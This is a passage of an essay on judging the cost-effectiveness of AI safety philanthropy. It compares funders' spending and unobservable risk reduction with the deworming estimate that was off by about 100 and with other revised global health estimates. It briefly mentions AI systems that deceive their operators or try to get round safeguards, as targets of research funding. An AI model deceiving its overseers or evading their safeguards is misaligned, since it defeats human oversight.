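# Judging the impact of alignment spending when the outcome cannot be observed

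## What alignment spending is meant to achieve, and why nobody can observe it

Alignment spending is money that donors give for research, training or policy work intended to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. Most of these donors want to lower existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The word "alignment" comes from the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, but the money also pays for work on computer security, legislation and recruiting researchers. Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. They will probably give well over $1 billion in 2026. Nobody has measured how much any of this spending has reduced the risk, and collecting more of the usual data would not settle the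 question.

### What the money buys, and who pays

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives typical examples of what it funds. Redwood Research develops safeguards meant to hold even if an AI system actively tries to get round them. A Stanford group built Cybench, which evaluators use before a model's release to test how well it can attack computer systems. The think tanks RAND and the Center for New American Security study how to enforce rules through AI chips and how to prevent the theft of trained models. MATS, a training programme, pairs early-career researchers with mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. By 2025, more than 4,500 people had taken BlueDot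 Impact's online courses.

Spending has grown fast. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), Coefficient Giving reported that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The other funders in the table come from the 1 November version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a tally by Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals.

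| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation, mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money | $351m | over $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund based in the UK and Sweden | no figure | $100m |
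| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | Pooled grant rounds, launched in July 2026 | $0 | $45m |

Many of these figures are guesses based on public statements, and some dollars are counted twice because funders give through one another. The OpenAI Foundation had not yet published a list of its grants in this area. Manifund also lists a higher 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, $409 million, because it adds up every public grant from two whole funds. With the smaller funders included, Manifund's rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. For comparison, Coefficient estimated philanthropy against climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024.

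### Putting a number on a grant

A cost-effectiveness estimate describes how much good a sum of money does, for example in dollars per life saved. Because most grants might succeed or fail, the estimate usually uses expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Small changes in existential risk are usually expressed in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

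Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existential risk from AI is 10%, and that a donor gives $10 million to a team working on a way to catch AI systems that deceive their operators. The method has a one-in-ten chance of working and being adopted by companies, which would cut the risk to 9.9%, a fall of 10 basis points. Otherwise the risk stays at 10%. The $10 million therefore buys an expected fall of 0.1 × 10 = 1 basis point.

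That gives the donor too much credit, because someone else might have paid. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. If there was a 60% chance that another funder would have supported the same team, the donor can take credit for 0.4 basis points, and the price rises to $25 million per basis point. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, 0.4 basis points equal 320,000 lives in expectation, or about $31 a life.

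If the one-in-ten chance were one in a thousand instead, the price would be about $3,100 a life. A sensible person might assign either probability to a research project, but the donor will never see any evidence that distinguishes between them.

### Three obstacles

A catastrophe of this kind happens once or never, so there is no frequency to count. In the example, the world survives with a probability of 90% if the method fails and 90.1% if it works. An observer who sees the world survive should therefore raise the odds that the method worked by only about a tenth of one percent. A conventional statistical test would need roughly 1.4 million worlds with the method and as many without it to detect the difference. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly survey of the field by Campos and Schiff, counts this among the field's peculiar difficulties, since some of the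 harms it worries about may only appear in the future, which limits useful feedback on which strategies work. Researchers can still test whether a safeguard catches misbehaviour in today's models, but they cannot test how much a good result there lowers the chance of disaster with the far stronger systems that the donor has in mind.

A second obstacle is that the donor never sees what would have happened without the grant. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) draws on two and a half years at Coefficient Giving to argue that the field's funders have a strong record of starting things that would not otherwise exist. His main public example is MATS, which was a student side project when it received its first $250,000 from Coefficient Giving in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows. Cohorts now number around 100, and the programme turns away well over 90% of applicants.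 These figures are good evidence that the programme grew, but much weaker evidence that it reduced risk. People who compete that hard for a place may well have found another way into AI safety, and Hazell naturally picked a success. He concedes that many of the most impressive cases are too sensitive to publish.

Sometimes a funder knows a little about what would have happened without a grant. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and wanted to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and Brewer thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them. Even here, the grant's effect depends on where those offers came from. If they came from other safety teams, the two researchers would probably have worked on safety anyway.

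Other donors in the field make this harder. Some grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any single source, so a dollar from someone else can, as Coefficient Giving explains, unlock roughly another dollar from Coefficient's own main backer. But an organisation may also need money less than it appears to. When a commenter wondered why well-regarded organisations still seemed short of money, Luke Muehlhauser (2026), in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, suggested among other explanations that an organisation may have just won a very large Coefficient grant that isn't widely known about yet. An outside donor's dollar might therefore have the effect of two dollars or of almost none, and the donor may have no way to find out which.

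The remaining obstacle is that the most important effects may lie in the far future, and it is unclear whether they are good or bad overall. If extinction also prevents all later generations, the 8 billion lives in the example are only a small part of the stakes, and the value of a basis point depends on how many people would have lived and on whether their never existing counts as a loss. A grant can also do more harm than good. Campos and Schiff recount how Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first organisations to work on extinction risk from AI, introduced the founders of DeepMind to his own lead donor, Peter Thiel. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which was also the first company with the declared aim of building AI as capable as humans in all areas. Nobody knows whether that introduction made the world safer. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026),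 an essay that Luc Brinkman co-wrote, starts from a similar doubt that Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell and a veteran of the field, has about whether his own work does good or harm.

### Malaria nets and company profits

Coefficient Giving also funds malaria programmes, whose near-term effects researchers can measure. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to World Health Organization figures cited in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026). One recent grant of $62.6 million pays for more than 16 million insecticide-treated nets in four parts of Nigeria, to protect over 27 million people. Researchers can hand out nets in some districts before others and count the deaths in both. Deaths are common enough to yield a rate, and the districts still waiting indicate what would have happened without the programme.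 Philosophers who argue for cluelessness, the view that nobody can justifiably say which of two actions has the better consequences overall, would add that the far-future effects of a net are as obscure as those of an AI safety grant, but researchers can still count deaths over the next few years.

A charity that distributes nets counts them instead of repeating such a trial in every village. The number of nets is a proxy, something observable that people measure in place of the outcome they care about. It is a credible proxy because trials have established roughly how many deaths a given number of nets prevents. AI safety has many proxies, such as papers, alumni and votes in a legislature, but no trial has established how many basis points of risk reduction they correspond to.

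If customers will not pay more than a company's product costs to provide, the company runs out of money and its founders learn of their mistake. Brinkman et al. explain why a safety project gets no such notice. Its impact is its adoption (how much people use the work) multiplied by its effectiveness (how much the work lowers the risk once in use). Low adoption is easy to spot, but low effectiveness may never be detected, a condition they call "hidden failure". A team might publish novel research on the inner workings of AI models, collect citations, see other laboratories take up its tools and have its grant renewed, even though the research does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Or it might do excellent work on a problem that has little to do with the catastrophe. The people who use, cite and fund the work are all guessing about its effectiveness, so a second funder's enthusiasm is not much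 of an independent check on the first's.

Knowing whether business or safety work is harder does not help a donor tell a working safety project from a failed one. One reader objected, perhaps correctly, that the comparison makes business look too easy. Far more people are trying to get rich than to prevent disaster, and competition weeds out those who are bad at it, so a newcomer has to be very good to make any profit.

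### Why there is no public evaluator

GiveWell is a charity evaluator that publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for global health programmes, and many small donors follow its recommendations. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, which Michaël Trazzi posted in September 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about doing the most good with donations, asked whether anyone published similar estimates for AI safety, even rough ones. As an example of the answer he wanted, he wrote that if some organisation received $10 million, the risk of extinction from AI by 2035 would fall by 0.01% to 0.1%. If those are percentage points, the cost is $1 million to $10 million per basis point (0.01 percentage points).

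Michael Dickens, who researches donation choices, answered that no such evaluator exists and that nobody could produce a figure like that with anything near GiveWell's rigour. He said somebody could make a very rough estimate, but only by making up inputs that readers would widely disagree about, and different inputs would radically change the result. Dickens thought nobody had tried until another participant reminded him of models that the forecaster Nuño Sempere had built in 2021. He still considers such estimates underrated and had recently made one himself, comparing a benchmark for how AI models treat animal welfare with ordinary animal advocacy. Artūrs Kaņepājs replied that the benchmark's cost, the one input in such a model that somebody can look up, was about a tenth of what Dickens had assumed.

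Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell before moving to AI safety grants at what is now Coefficient Giving, pointed to how quickly the field changes. One of the malaria studies behind GiveWell's work, by Cissé and colleagues, took eight years from start to publication. A line of AI safety research can come into fashion and go out again in much less time, and an election can badly hurt the prospects of a group that works with one political party. Each estimate is therefore soon out of date. Comparing the results with those of GiveWell's charities would also mean taking a position on population ethics and on how many beings will exist in the far future.

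Other reasons given in the thread concerned incentives. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, said that AI safety is a close-knit field where opinions travel by word of mouth, and that publicly criticizing acquaintances takes a thick skin. The big funders get their money whether or not they publish their analyses, and publishing exposes them to attack. Zabel thought there were too few small and mid-sized donors to make public estimates worth the effort. These reasons would explain the lack of a public evaluator even if good estimates were possible, so the lack alone does not prove that they are impossible. A Longview Philanthropy staff member wrote in the thread that Longview uses unpublished estimates when it advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety.

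According to 80,000 Hours, most funders decide on AI safety grants using personal heuristics, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants, and use calculation to help with smaller questions such as a bill's chance of passing. Hazell guessed, after 20 minutes' work, that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend such grants. At $1 billion a year, that is $17 million to $33 million each. Muehlhauser says Coefficient's staff have learned from more than a decade of watching what their grants did or did not achieve, with access to private information about grantees. They have surely learned which teams complete their projects, but like everyone else, they cannot observe whether a completed project lowered the risk.

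Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed with Trazzi's other respondents that a single ranking would fail. He suggested the narrower task of stating a set of assumptions about AI and estimating what an extra million dollars would do if they hold. Donors could then use the estimate whose assumptions match their own views. Chen wrote in 2025 that Manifund would probably publish some rudimentary results soon. When a reader asked about them in April 2026, there was one analysis, of YouTube channels about AI safety, and Manifund was not preparing any others.

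## The deworming estimate that was wrong by a factor of about 100

Trazzi wanted somebody to make estimates for AI safety like GiveWell's, which cover programmes that researchers can test in trials. Estimates for such programmes can still be badly wrong. In 2011, GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* showed that donors had relied for about five years on a figure for the cost of deworming that was too low by a factor of about 100.

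Deworming means giving people, usually schoolchildren, pills that kill parasitic worms. Soil-transmitted helminths (roundworm, whipworm and hookworm) live in the gut and can cause diarrhoea and anaemia, and perhaps impair growth and learning. Schistosomiasis, caused by a worm that people catch from fresh water, can gradually damage the intestines and urinary system. Treatment costs around $0.50 per person and has no serious side effects, according to Giving What We Can's *Neglected Tropical Diseases* (2012), so programmes treat whole schools without testing anyone first. Children soon catch worms again, so programmes have to repeat the treatment every six months or every year.

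Health economists compare programmes such as deworming and tuberculosis treatment using the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. They give each condition a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (death). Blindness has a weight of 0.6, so five years of blindness amount to 3 DALYs. Anaemia has a weight of 0.024, so it takes about 42 people with anaemia for a year to add up to one DALY. Economists then divide a programme's cost by the DALYs it prevents to get dollars per DALY.

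The deworming figure came from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a 2006 report from a joint project of the World Bank, the World Health Organization and two other bodies. The Gates Foundation paid for most of it. Eighteen specialists wrote the chapter on worms, which put the cost of treating soil-transmitted helminths at $3.41 per DALY but did not include the calculation. Only hygiene promotion had a lower estimated cost per DALY in the report. GiveWell worked out that, by these figures, a dollar spent on deworming bought as much health as $34 spent on family planning or more than $90 on drug-resistant tuberculosis.

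### How donors used the figure

Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give more and to choose charities by effectiveness, launched in 2009 with an estimate of around $5 per DALY for deworming, the best figure it could find for any charitable programme. Its two top charities were the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) and Deworm the World. The charity evaluator GiveWell explained in *Neglected tropical disease charities* (2010) why it would not recommend either. SCI had refused to share its budget, and Deworm the World had not answered two emails. Both worked through governments, and GiveWell could not tell how much of their money paid for treatment and how much for advocacy.

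Deworm the World spent about 74% of its money on technical assistance and on expanding programmes in Kenya and India. A reply in the comments, written on Giving What We Can's behalf, argued that donors did not need to know how it spent the rest. Even if it wasted all of that money, the cost would rise from $3.4 to $3.4 ÷ 0.74 = $4.6 per DALY, which is still slightly below DCP2's most optimistic figure for tuberculosis treatment and far below its figure for mosquito nets.

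The arithmetic is correct, but the $3.4 figure was seriously wrong. The assumption about waste was deliberately harsh, but it only allowed for faults in the charity. With the figure GiveWell later calculated, the same division gives about $441. GiveWell objected at the time that advising a government on deworming differs from deworming children, and that cost-effectiveness figures usually come from unusually well-run programmes.

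The estimate already looked doubtful in March 2010, when Holden Karnofsky noted in GiveWell's post *Cost-effectiveness estimates* that the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer had estimated the cost of similar pills in a Kenyan trial at $280 per DALY. DCP2's figures for schistosomiasis also looked odd beside those for treating both kinds of worm together. Karnofsky guessed that somebody had switched two numbers. Will Crouch of Giving What We Can asked the World Bank and learned that the printed range of $3.36 to $6.92 per DALY had a stray decimal point. The correct range, $336 to $692, appeared on another page of the same report.

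Crouch thought this hardly counted against cost-effectiveness estimates, since anything can contain a typo. He also argued that a donor choosing between charities needs to know only their relative cost-effectiveness, so an optimistic bias throughout DCP2 would do little harm. That is true if the bias affects every programme equally, but a mistake in one programme's figure would still distort the comparison.

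### How GiveWell got the spreadsheet

GiveWell wanted to examine one DCP2 estimate in detail, and it chose this one partly because it ranked so high. Staff first wrote to Peter Hotez, the chapter's lead author, who sent some papers and referred them to another scholar for the calculation. That scholar referred them to two more, who sent further references. When a long exchange did not explain the number, GiveWell asked a volunteer, Jonah Sinick, to make his own estimate from the sources it had received. His cost per DALY was much higher than the published one, even though he used the inputs that the chapter's authors had suggested.

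The scholars then sent the spreadsheet and a table of infection figures that somebody had copied into it. The table's labels were ambiguous, and the people involved in the calculation disagreed about what the numbers meant. GiveWell tracked down a researcher who had worked on the table. She sent the unpublished paper it came from and confirmed that the spreadsheet was based on a misreading of the table. In all, GiveWell corresponded with six scholars over several months.

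Once staff could see the calculation, they noticed that nearly all the benefit came from treating a single symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. In the Latin American part of the spreadsheet, about 22% of schoolchildren (45,060 out of 208,530) had this impairment. Its disability weight was 0.463, not far below the weight for blindness, and a single pill counted as removing it completely for a year.

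GiveWell checked these inputs against the *Global Burden of Disease*, a companion volume to DCP2. If 22% of Latin America's 110 million children aged 5 to 14 had a condition with that weight, they would lose 0.22 × 110 million × 0.463 = 11.2 million DALYs a year. The official figure for all roundworm symptoms was 31,000 in those children and 915,000 in the entire world.

### The five errors

| What was wrong | What it should have been | Effect on the inputs |
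|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet counted every child at risk of cognitive impairment as impaired | About 5% of those at risk | 20 times too many cases of impairment, for all three worms |
| It used the number of cases per million schoolchildren for a group of only 208,530 | Cases in proportion to the group | About 5 times too many cases of every symptom |
| Roundworm's cognitive impairment had the weight that belonged to blockage of the intestine | 0.024 instead of 0.463 | Severity about 19 times too high |
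| Two whipworm symptoms had each other's weights | The reverse | Whipworm's burden nearly 4 times too high in the original calculation |
| The severe whipworm symptom lasted 0.05 years | 12 months | Duration 20 times too short |

Multiplied together, the first three errors overstated the burden of roundworm's cognitive impairment by a factor of about 1,800. The overall estimate was off by less because the errors for other symptoms were smaller. Correcting the first three errors raised the estimated cost from $3.41 to $515 per DALY. Correcting both whipworm errors then lowered it to $326.43, so those two had made deworming look less cost-effective.

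One of the errors, the wrong roundworm weight, came from the *Global Burden of Disease* rather than the spreadsheet. It was in both the 1996 edition and the later one. Colin Mathers, one of the book's authors, told GiveWell that he and his colleagues had already noticed the swap and corrected it in the World Health Organization's own files. The correction had never reached the people calculating the cost of deworming.

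GiveWell sent a draft of its findings to several scholars, including those who had produced the estimate, and they confirmed the major errors. GiveWell thought the true cost was lower than $326. DCP2 had deliberately counted only short-term effects, and adding lasting impairment lowered the figure to $138. Sinick's separate estimate was about $83, mainly because he used a lower price per treatment. GiveWell's best guess for deworming overall was $30 to $80 per DALY, which is 9 to 23 times the published figure.

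The people checking the estimate made mistakes too. GiveWell's first email to the spreadsheet's author missed one of the five errors and mishandled the long-term effects. A little over a year later, David Barry, a GiveWell supporter, reviewed its newer deworming model. In *Guest post from David Barry about deworming cost-effectiveness*, he reported a faulty formula in GiveWell's sheet, which shifted the result by about 10%, and one more error in the DCP2 file.

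### Why the programmes' results did not reveal the mistake

The spreadsheet implied that about a fifth of the children in a Latin American deworming programme would recover from an impairment nearly as disabling as blindness. No such recovery took place, and nobody noticed that it hadn't. Programmes record how many children take the pills, and sometimes how many still have worms. Both numbers would have been the same whether the benefit per child was what donors believed or a hundredth of it.

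GiveWell found the errors because it could open the file and compare it with what other researchers knew about worms. It acknowledged that it would have found nothing if the scholars had been less willing to help. It also thought that any worm specialist who checked the estimate independently would have caught the errors, and concluded that none had. An AI safety donor who publishes a spreadsheet gives readers the same chance to catch a misread table or a misplaced decimal. Checking the inputs would be harder, because nobody has an independent total, like the 31,000 DALYs for roundworm, to compare them with.

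In the comments on GiveWell's post, the philosopher Nick Beckstead and GiveWell's Alexander Berger discussed how much this error should discredit the rest of DCP2. Beckstead gave a 90% probability that simple computational errors would not put another highly rated estimate off by a factor of 100, and 70% that they would not put it off by a factor of 10. He thought the estimates were therefore reliable enough to keep using. Berger replied that 97% of all DCP2's estimates lay within a factor of 100 of their average, and 69% within a factor of 10. If errors were as common as Beckstead supposed, every programme in the report could be equally good, and the whole ranking could be due to mistakes.

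Berger's reply shows that an error rate that sounds tolerable can obscure the differences a donor wants to see. It does not establish that the ranking was worthless, because Beckstead's percentages were guesses made after seeing one bad chapter. Crouch, who called GiveWell's work extremely valuable, concluded that cost-effectiveness research deserved more funding worldwide, since simple improvements to the estimates could bring large gains. Karnofsky had argued before the errors were published that donors should not take such estimates literally. He thought the calculation was too crude even apart from its mistakes, and leaned against using DCP2's figures at all in choosing charities.

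### From health to earnings

By 2012 Giving What We Can had raised its cost estimate from $5 to around $170 per DALY, based on a new GiveWell model. It still thought deworming might be as cost-effective as mosquito nets. It argued that the charities hand their programmes over to governments, and so cause years of treatment that they do not pay for. This might multiply the benefit by five, though nobody had measured the effect.

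That year GiveWell also changed what it was trying to estimate. More than half of the DALYs in its health model came from lasting impairment, and Barry complained that the standard weight for this, 0.024, seemed to have been chosen for little reason other than being small. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, had pooled 42 studies and found no significant evidence that treating whole populations for soil-transmitted worms improved weight, haemoglobin or school performance. GiveWell turned instead to a follow-up of Miguel and Kremer's trial. Some Kenyan schools had started deworming in 1998 or 1999 and others in 2001, so pupils in the earlier schools received about 2.4 more years of treatment. Among former pupils who worked for wages as young adults, those from the earlier schools earned about 29% more than those from the later schools.

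Only a sixth of the sample worked for wages, and this was one trial in one district. In 2015 other researchers reanalysed the original study and found errors and missing data, which set off an online quarrel known as the "worm wars" (Green, 2022, *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*). Later surveys followed the same people for 20 years. When pooled, they show incomes about 11% higher among those who had more deworming, but the effect on earnings alone is not statistically significant (p = 0.297), and the effect on consumption narrowly misses the usual threshold (p = 0.058).

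GiveWell multiplies the trial's 11% result by 0.13, a "replicability adjustment" for what a perfect repeat of the trial would probably find, and gets 1.4%. Without the trial, it would have expected an effect of around 1%, based on the evidence on health and other possible mechanisms. Twenty years of data therefore raised its estimate by about 0.4 percentage points, and most of the final number comes from what GiveWell believed beforehand.

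### A revision that raised the estimates

GiveWell now measures cost-effectiveness in multiples of what GiveDirectly achieves by giving cash to poor people, and for several years it has looked for programmes at least 10 times as cost-effective. One of the largest inputs for deworming is the worm burden, which is how heavily infected the children in a programme are compared with those in the Kenyan trial. Infections during the trial were extraordinarily heavy, partly because of El Niño, so GiveWell discounts the estimated benefits of every current programme.

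GiveWell used to measure worm burden by the average number of worm eggs in stool samples. GiveWell's *Summary of 2020 Worm Burden Model* explains that a few heavily infected people can distort that average, and that light infections probably do little harm. The new model excluded light infections and counted each heavy infection as four moderate ones. The estimated cost-effectiveness of the END Fund, a charity that supports deworming in several countries, rose from 4.8 to 10.5 times that of cash transfers, mainly because of Angola. The estimate for Sightsavers rose from 7.2 to 11.2 times. Deworm the World's overall figure barely changed, and some individual programmes fell below the level GiveWell was willing to fund.

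Checking can raise an estimate as well as lower it, and here it raised the END Fund's from well below the usual bar to just above it. The increase came from a change in GiveWell's opinion about which infections matter, not from new evidence that Angolan children had benefited more than expected. GiveWell warned that the fourfold weight was highly uncertain. It also said the END Fund's new total might be misleading, because it had not looked into where the charity would spend additional money or updated the charity's cost per treatment since 2017.

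### Do the gains fade, and does somebody else pay for them?

GiveWell had assumed that the gain in income starts eight years after treatment and stays constant for 40 years. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute, which looks for cost-effective ways to increase happiness, tried to replicate the model and noticed that the gains in the Kenyan surveys shrank over time. It calculated that they fell by 12% a year. If that decline continued for all 40 years, it would remove 60% of the total benefit, and nearly all the deworming charities GiveWell recommended would have been less than 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

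GiveWell already knew about the decline but had never publicly explained why it ignored the pattern. It regarded the surveys as noisy measurements of one constant effect, and it said its 87% discount was already severe. The Institute found the second reason suspect because an analyst who finds a specific error should not adjust an unrelated input to keep the answer plausible.

In 2023 GiveWell partly conceded and cut its estimate by 10%. The effect on earnings had dropped from roughly 23% after ten years to 7% after fifteen and 4% after twenty. But many participants were still in school at the first survey, and the researchers only began to count farm profits at the second. GiveWell also reviewed ten long-term studies of other childhood programmes and conditions. Three showed fading effects on income, two showed growing effects and five had mixed results. GiveWell gave equal weight to a constant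 effect and a fading one. In the fading version, it shrank each survey's result most of the way towards its prior of 1%, to 1.6%, 1.5% and 1.3%. This shrinkage and the half weight on the fading version explain most of the gap between a 60% cut and a 10% cut.

Lewit-Mendes, Joshi and colleagues at SoGive, another charity evaluator, raised a different problem after about 200 hours of research. Around 50 trials had found that mass deworming does little for children's health or schooling in the short run, so it was unclear why it would noticeably raise their incomes 20 years later. Perhaps it made them slightly more productive, which was enough to win them better-paid jobs that would otherwise have gone to someone else. If so, part of their gain was a loss to other workers. Comparing the two groups of schools cannot reveal this loss, and if some of those workers had attended the comparison schools,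 their loss makes the measured difference larger.

GiveWell had deducted 3% for this possibility. SoGive's larger deduction lowered the result to 7 to 12 times cash, depending on the charity. Smaller changes lowered it further to 6 to 10 times, compared with GiveWell's 12 to 19. Lewit-Mendes and colleagues say that others could reasonably disagree with their deduction, which rests partly on intuition and on time that some of them had spent near the trial area. They are right that the trial leaves the question open. Settling it would require measuring what happened to incomes across the whole local labour market.

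### Recent estimates

GiveWell took the four deworming charities off its list of top charities in August 2022, but they could still receive grants from it. Green reports that GiveWell did this because it was uncertain whether deworming has much effect, even though it still expected deworming to be highly cost-effective on average.

The averages also hide large differences between places. Before the 2023 adjustment, the estimates ran from 38.3 times cash for Deworm the World in Kenya to −1 for a programme on an island of Zanzibar, according to Kaplan, who works on GiveWell's communications. The Kenyan figure was too high. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (2024) explains that the model assumed worms would return to their original level if treatment stopped. But a 2021 survey had found soil-transmitted worms 82% less common in Kenya than in 2012, and the World Health Organization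 now advises that programmes can stop once infections are rare enough. GiveWell therefore set aside its estimates of about 35 times cash for Kenya and more than 150 for two Indian states. It kept its estimates of 11 to 15 for Nigeria and 10 for one province of Pakistan. In a later grant, GiveWell continued to support Nigeria but gave Kenya and Pakistan only exit funding.

Researchers are still publishing results from the Kenyan trial. In the forthcoming paper *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming*, Miguel reports that children born to participants who had received more deworming were 23% less likely to die before age five, a reduction of 17 deaths per 1,000 births. That would be a large benefit on top of any increase in earnings, but it comes from the same trial, so it does not address the worry that conditions in that one district were unusual in the late 1990s.

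GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) reviews the results of about $10 million in grants that GiveWell had directed since 2013 to help Indian states run their deworming days. In five of those states, government data show the share of children treated rising from about 55% to 80% within three years of the charity's arrival. If the charity caused all of that rise, the grants did 25 times as much good as giving the same money as cash. But treatment might have spread anyway, GiveWell had not paid for a survey beforehand, and the charity's own surveys did not agree well with the government's. GiveWell's best guess is 8 times cash, with 2 and 16 as its pessimistic and optimistic values, and it would make the grants again. It did not revisit its assumption about how much a dewormed child later earns. The review could therefore improve GiveWell's estimate of how many extra children were treated, but not its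 estimate of the value of treating each one, which is the estimate DCP2 had got wrong.

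## Other global health estimates that changed when they were checked

The factor of 100 in the deworming case was unusual. Evaluators have since rechecked many other estimates of what global health programmes achieve, and most of the large changes were by a factor of two to five. More of the estimates fell than rose, but one of the biggest changes was an increase in the estimate for the cash transfers that GiveWell uses as its benchmark.

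### Two programmes that disappointed when they grew

VillageReach, GiveWell's top charity from 2009, delivered vaccines to rural clinics in Mozambique so that the clinics would not run out. GiveWell estimated from a 2002–2007 pilot project in one province that the charity could save a life for under $1,000. According to GiveWell's *Rethinking VillageReach's pilot project* (2012), donors gave over $2 million in three years because of the recommendation.

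VillageReach used the money to expand, but the expansion went badly. In March 2012 GiveWell reported that deliveries had taken place in only 11 of 16 months in one province and 11 of 14 in another, largely because government money for staff allowances and fuel kept running out. VillageReach cut its plans from eight provinces to four, and its costs in those four rose by $1.88 million. The provinces it dropped had lower vaccination rates, so they had the most children still to reach. GiveWell concluded that the cost per additional vaccinated child had risen substantially, but had not yet worked out by how much.

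Poor data from the new provinces also made GiveWell wonder how good the pilot's data had been. It looked again at how often clinics had run out of vaccines, compared vaccination rates in the pilot province with those of its neighbours, and became less confident that VillageReach had caused the improvement. This weakened the estimate more than the delays did, because the case for the charity depended entirely on the pilot.

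No Lean Season started with stronger evidence. It offered poor families in northern Bangladesh a small loan, enough for a bus ticket and some food, so that one member could look for work elsewhere in the hungry months before the rice harvest. In a 2008 randomised trial, a similar offer raised the share of households sending a migrant by about 22 percentage points, and migrants' families consumed around 30% more. GiveWell made the programme a top charity in 2017. A trial of the much larger version that year found no effect on migration, and therefore none on income. GiveWell dropped it in 2018, and Evidence Action, the charity that ran it, closed it in 2019. Economists who had worked on the programme later traced the failure partly to loan officers' tendency to lend to people who would have migrated anyway.

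### StrongMinds

StrongMinds treats depression with group talking therapy, mostly among women in Uganda and Zambia. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute estimated, using people's own ratings of their lives, that a dollar to StrongMinds did about nine times as much good as a dollar to GiveDirectly. GiveWell reviewed the calculation in 2023 and estimated about 2.3 times.

The Institute then reviewed more trials, corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and assumed a smaller benefit for the rest of the patient's household. Within about two years, its estimate fell by more than half, to 3.7 times in late 2023, and then rose to 5.3 times a year later.

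Comparisons between the Institute's own figures also depend on the assumptions it chooses. In *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), Giving What We Can replaced some assumptions in the Institute's analysis of a malaria net charity with ones the Institute had used for another charity. The nets then looked substantially more cost-effective, although Giving What We Can called the result highly uncertain.

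### Malaria nets

The evidence for nets is far better than for any of these programmes and includes many randomised trials. Even so, GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for nets, has changed a good deal. It was about $2,300 in 2012, $3,400 in 2013 and $5,500 in the early 2020s. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that GiveWell expects its largest grant ever to prevent about 67,000 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which comes to roughly $4,100 per death prevented.

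Some of that increase does not come from errors. US inflation would turn $2,300 in 2012 into roughly $3,300 today. The average also depends on where the nets go. In 2023 GiveWell estimated that nets were 4.8 times as cost-effective as cash transfers in Chad and 17.3 times as cost-effective in Guinea. The figure also includes a guess about what other funders would have done. The new grant will lead to the distribution of 92 million nets, but GiveWell thinks half of them would have been distributed without it.

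Before making this grant, GiveWell checked the trial evidence against what had happened in Congo. Net campaigns there reach different provinces at different times, so GiveWell's researchers could compare children born just after a campaign with children born just before one. GiveWell told donors in May and June 2026 that the campaigns had cut the risk of death by about a quarter. GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* puts the fall in deaths at 16%, or 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3.

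GiveWell's model predicts 28% fewer malaria deaths in the first year after a campaign. Malaria may cause up to half of all child deaths in the areas studied, so the model implies a fall of at most 14% in child deaths overall. The measured fall of 16% is reassuringly close to that, but it is imprecise, and the data would also fit a much smaller effect or none. GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.

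### The Happier Lives Institute's dozen doubts

In 2022, GiveWell attributed 34% of the value of nets to the extra money that children protected from malaria would earn as adults. McGuire, Plant and Dupret (2022) found this suspicious in *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers*, because it implied that a dollar spent on nets raised incomes four times as much as a dollar handed out as cash.

The evidence for the income effect came from campaigns that wiped out malaria in other parts of the world, mostly in the mid-twentieth century. GiveWell had reduced the effect by 30% to allow for differences between those places and the ones where the Against Malaria Foundation works. The critics pointed out that malaria had killed about 203 people per 100,000 each year in the places studied, compared with 73 where the foundation works. If the benefit is proportional to the amount of malaria, GiveWell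 should keep 73 ÷ 203 = 36% of the effect instead of 70%. That nearly halves the income benefit and lowers the total value of nets by 17%.

McGuire and colleagues suggested several other changes to the estimate for nets:

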